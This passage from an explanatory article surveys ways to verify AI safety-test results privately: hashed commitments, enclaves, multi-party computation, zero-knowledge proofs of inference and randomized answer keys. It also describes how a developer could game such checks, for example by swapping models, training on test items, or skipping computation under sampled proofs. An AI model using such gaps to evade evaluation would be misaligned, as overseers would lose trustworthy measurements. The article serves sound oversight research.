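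The auditor then asks for a task, say number 617. The tester shows her the task, its random number, and the ten fingerprints she needs to repeat the pairing from that task up to the root. If she arrives at the published root, task 617 belongs to the committed test. The ten fingerprints take up only 320 bytes and reveal nothing about the content of the other 999 tasks.

Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, propose spot checks of this kind for private benchmarking, their term for testing models on data that the models' owners never see. They compare commitments to locked boxes. The tester hands over a locked box for every item, the auditor picks some at random, and the tester has to open them. If more than 5% of the items are faulty, the chance that 100 random boxes contain no faulty item is less than 0.6%. The auditor must choose after receiving the boxes, because otherwise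 the tester could make sure that the chosen ones are good.

After the test, the tester could also build a tree from the transcripts and grades so an auditor could spot-check the grading in the same way.

Rajore and colleagues point out that a dishonest tester could still show the auditor a good test and run a bad one on the model. To rule this out, the tester has to prove that the items it ran match the commitment the auditor checked.

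### Running the test on sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can check that match automatically. It is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also contains a secret key from its manufacturer, which it uses to sign a statement of exactly what software is running in the enclave. A remote user can check this statement, called an attestation, before sending anything secret.

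In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) present a system for testing AI models in enclaves. The enclave starts from software that anyone can inspect and creates a new encryption key. After checking the attestation, the developer encrypts its model with this key and sends it to the enclave, and the tester does the same with the test items and scoring code. Only the enclave can decrypt them. It runs the test and releases a single overall score and a signed statement that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, the code and the items. The statement goes into a public log.

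Anyone could then confirm that the model matching one fingerprint scored 430 on the test matching another, without the developer having seen the tasks or the tester having seen the weights. If an auditor had already checked random tasks against the test's fingerprint, the tester could not have switched to a different test.

The company could still sell a different model from the one it submitted. To prevent this, Schnabl and colleagues propose serving customers from a second enclave, which signs every reply and stops if the model's fingerprint doesn't match the tested model's. That requires the company to run its whole service in enclaves.

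Even an honest company may be unable to show that the model tested for dangerous capabilities matches the one customers use. Bucknall and colleagues explain that testers often want a version without safeguards, to measure the most the model can do. That version has a different fingerprint from the customers' version, and comparing the fingerprints doesn't show how similar the models are.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, in an Amazon enclave without a graphics chip. They had to compress the model to fit it into memory, which partly explains why it answered 51.4% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, while the uncompressed model on a graphics chip answered 58.9%. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 on the graphics chip. Every 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about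 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the graphics chip.

Most of that extra cost came from the missing graphics chip. Some graphics chips now have a confidential mode of their own, and its overhead is small:

- Rajore and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B on an Nvidia H100 chip and measured 0.0535 seconds per question in confidential mode, compared with 0.0530 normally.
- Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that H100 chips processed 4% to 8% less text in confidential mode.
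- Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1% to 3% on Nvidia's newer B200 chips with the right settings, but 30% to 40% with standard software. Their employer, Confidential.ai, has an interest in the technology.

A large developer therefore can't easily refuse such a test on grounds of cost.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tried enclaves on a small scale. According to Bucknall and colleagues, its 2024 proof of concept could run only benchmarks, and it hid the model's weights from the tester but not its architecture, which many developers also treat as a trade secret. An OpenMined proposal from 2023 used software that let outsiders query a private model, but the developer had to read and approve all of the auditor's code.

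Everyone who relies on an enclave has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves, for example by inferring secrets from side channels such as timing. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. But each additional machine also holds the model and the tasks, and a flaw in any one machine could leak them.

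An enclave that releases only a score also hides the transcripts. OpenAI's staff discovered by reading transcripts that a variable name was giving away answers in one of their biology tests. The developer and tester could agree to let an auditor read some of the transcripts, but she would see both the tasks and the model's answers, so they would again have to trust a person.

### Calculating with numbers neither side can read

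Secure multi-party computation hides the test from the developer and the model from the tester without special hardware. Suppose the developer's secret number is 7, the tester's is 5, and they want to know only the total. The developer splits 7 into 52 and −45 and sends the 52 to the tester. The tester splits 5 into 36 and −31 and sends the −31 to the developer. The developer adds its two numbers and gets −76, while the tester gets 88. These add up to 12, and neither side has shown the other its secret number.

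With only two secrets, each side can work out the other's by subtraction. It can't do that when thousands of secret numbers go into one score. Additions like this one take little work, but multiplications require the two computers to exchange more messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every token.

Rajore and colleagues measured the computing overhead with EzPC, a system for calculations of this kind. Llama 2 7B took 12.27 seconds per question, about 230 times as long as usual. A test of 5,153 short questions would take nearly 18 hours, and the two computers would exchange about 199,000 gigabytes. That may be acceptable for a test of short questions, but an agent can read and write thousands of times as much text on a single cyber task as a model does on one such question.

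The fastest systems, including this one, also assume that both sides follow the procedure honestly. If a developer entered a weaker model than the one it plans to sell, the calculation would not reveal the switch. Both sides must also know the model's architecture.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. To prove what a model answered, the developer writes the model's calculation as a long list of equations and commits to every intermediate value. The developer then combines the equations into two polynomials (expressions such as 3*x*² + 2*x*) that are identical only if every equation holds.

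A checker can compare two polynomials at one random point instead of comparing them in full. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so if the checker picks the point from 10^37 possibilities, a false claim has almost no chance of passing. This is why checking a proof can take far less work than repeating the calculation.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that applies such proofs to AI tests. Each of the model's answers comes with a proof that includes the fingerprint of its secret weights. Together, the proofs show that one fixed model gave all the answers. A customer who later suspects that the company has switched models can challenge it to prove that a particular reply came from a model with the same fingerprint. Each challenge covers only one reply,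 but a company that faces random challenges risks being caught whenever it uses a cheaper model.

These proofs protect the model much better than the test. Bucknall and colleagues object that the developer has to see the questions, since whoever makes the proof needs both the questions and the weights. South and colleagues suggest that a tester could publish only the fingerprint of a private test, but that would hide the questions from the public and not from the developer.

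For a single test, the tester can solve this problem by sending the questions only after the developer has published the fingerprint of its finished model. The developer then can't train that model on the questions without changing its fingerprint. But it can train its next model on them, so the tester would need new questions every time.

Grading needs its own proof. This is easy for multiple-choice questions, where a computer only compares each answer with the key. South and colleagues expect it to be much harder when the model writes code, because the proof would also have to cover running the code. Proving the grade on a cyber test would be harder still, since the grade depends on what happens in a simulated network.

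### Proofs for large models

In 2024 these proofs were too slow to use on any model that people would want to test for safety. South and colleagues' largest language model had 250,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, while leading models have hundreds of billions. Proving one token of its output took 2,781 seconds, or 46 minutes. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take more than three days unless several computers shared the work.

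Two systems from November 2026 are far faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented a system for open models and compared it with FlashProve. The table also includes the earlier system zkLLM, using measurements from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

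| System | Model and number of parameters | Time to make a proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues' tool | nanoGPT, 250,000 | 2,781 seconds for one token | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run of the model | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

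Sable's proof costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. If each of 1,000 test questions needed that many tokens, proving all the answers would cost about $64 and take 26 hours on one graphics chip. But each proof reveals a little about the model's calculations, and Solberg estimates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. This leak doesn't matter for models whose weights are already public.

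FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token of a reply. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary system needs to process a prompt. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives a similar range of 70 to 95 times. A company could hardly do that for every customer, but it could for a safety test that it runs once per release.

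Agent tests need proofs of much longer calculations. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proved a complete run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.28 seconds. A cyber tester would also have to show that the simulated network had responded correctly.

Sable and FlashProve both prove results about a slightly altered copy of the model. AI companies run their models with rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding can vary with the chip and the number of requests it handles at once. Proofs need exact arithmetic, so these systems convert the model to whole numbers. Solberg found that the converted Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. For two newer Qwen models, the conversion changed scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, by at most 1.7 percentage points. A change of that size on the cyber test would be 17 tasks, more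 than half the 30-task gap between the model's score of 430 and the threshold of 400.

To save work, Song's system instead checks a random sample of the calculations that the company really ran, allowing for rounding. With the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work per proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also relies on sampling. The company puts its record of the calculation into a tree of fingerprints, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and reveals the parts that the checker picks. This takes almost no computation compared with a full proof, but it could miss a small change in a part that the checker didn't pick.

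### Publishing a test with randomized answers

In 2025, Ishida and colleagues proposed publishing the test with a partly randomized answer key, which keeps the highest expected score below 100% for any model that hasn't trained on the key. A score above that maximum is a sign of contamination. The method doesn't require secret questions or access to the model's weights.

Suppose a test question has two correct answers, such as 11 and 13 for a prime number between 10 and 15, and the tester picks one for the answer key by tossing a coin. A model that always answers correctly will match the key only half the time. On 1,000 such questions it would score about 500, and it would score above 550 by luck less than once in 1,000 attempts. A model that scores 600 has almost certainly learned the key.

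A score below the ceiling can still be inflated. A model that can answer 40% of the questions should score about 200. If it had also memorized the answer key to 300 of them, it would score about 440, which is more than twice as high but still under the ceiling of 500. The developer could also train the model on similar questions, which can raise its score to the ceiling but not above it.

The coin tosses have to be fair, because if the tester tended to choose the more obvious answer, an uncontaminated model with the same tendency could score above the ceiling and look contaminated. Randomizing the key also makes scores less precise. A model that could solve 430 of the 1,000 questions would match about 215 answers in the key, and the randomness of the tosses would typically shift an estimate of its true score by about 21 questions in either direction.

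This method suits public tests on which developers want high scores. It would not help with the cyber test, where the developer wants a low score and would never come near the ceiling.
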